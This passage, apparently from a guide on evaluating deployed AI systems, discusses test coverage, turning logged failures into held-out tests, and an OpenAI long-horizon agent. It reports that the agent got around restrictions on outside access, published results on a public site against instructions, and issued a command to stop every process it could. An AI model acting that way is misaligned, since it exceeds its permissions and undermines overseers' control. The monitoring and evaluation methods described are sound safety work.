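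Here a comparison could well have revealed the gap, provided that developers recorded both length and topic. It would not have shown that the safeguards weakened, because that requires graded responses. The combination of length and topic is also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would include about 50, and probably only some of those would come from long conversations. A table with one row per conversation would also miss warning signs spread over several conversations, which the May 2026 update also dealt with.

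The third case is an OpenAI agent built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff noticed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. In one, the model got around restrictions on outside access and published its results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps can lead to a bad result even if each step looks acceptable.

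To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 2026 had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran, so it is hard to know how much to trust the result.

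Run time was an obvious factor to compare, since the model was meant to work for longer than earlier ones. OpenAI says that tests should match the distribution and length of real runs. A comparison could have shown that long runs were untested, but only after the first users had produced a log. This is a good reason to begin with a few closely monitored users.

### Turning logged failures into tests

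The support assistant's 800 long English sessions with write access contain about 40 failures a month. Developers can turn these failures into tests by removing personal details, restoring the account data that the assistant saw, and writing down what a correct response would do. The new tests cover the condition with real requests and show whether a later version repeats an old mistake. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that its long-running model also behaved more safely in real use when it improved on tests built from incidents.

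Developers can't use such tests to estimate how often the assistant fails, because they chose requests it had already failed. If the assistant gets each of these 40 requests wrong half the time, an unchanged version would pass about 20 of them on a second run, which could look like a large improvement. Developers can avoid this mistake by running the old and new versions several times each on the same cases.

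Training on the same cases creates a worse problem. If the assistant passes all 40 cases after being trained on them, it may have learned to confirm refunds properly or may only have memorised the 40 answers. Developers could instead train it on 20 cases and keep the other 20 for testing. If the new version passes all 20 training cases but only 11 of the test cases, the fix has not generalised well. Cases from the same customer, and variants of the same request, need to be in the same group of 20.

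Cluitmans measured each round on new drives, which let him notice that his monitor had become oversensitive. Developers can also test on new data by drawing a fresh random sample from the cell each month. They should stop counting a case as a test once they have trained on it. If they train on all 300 replays from the long English sessions, that cell will once again have no tests.
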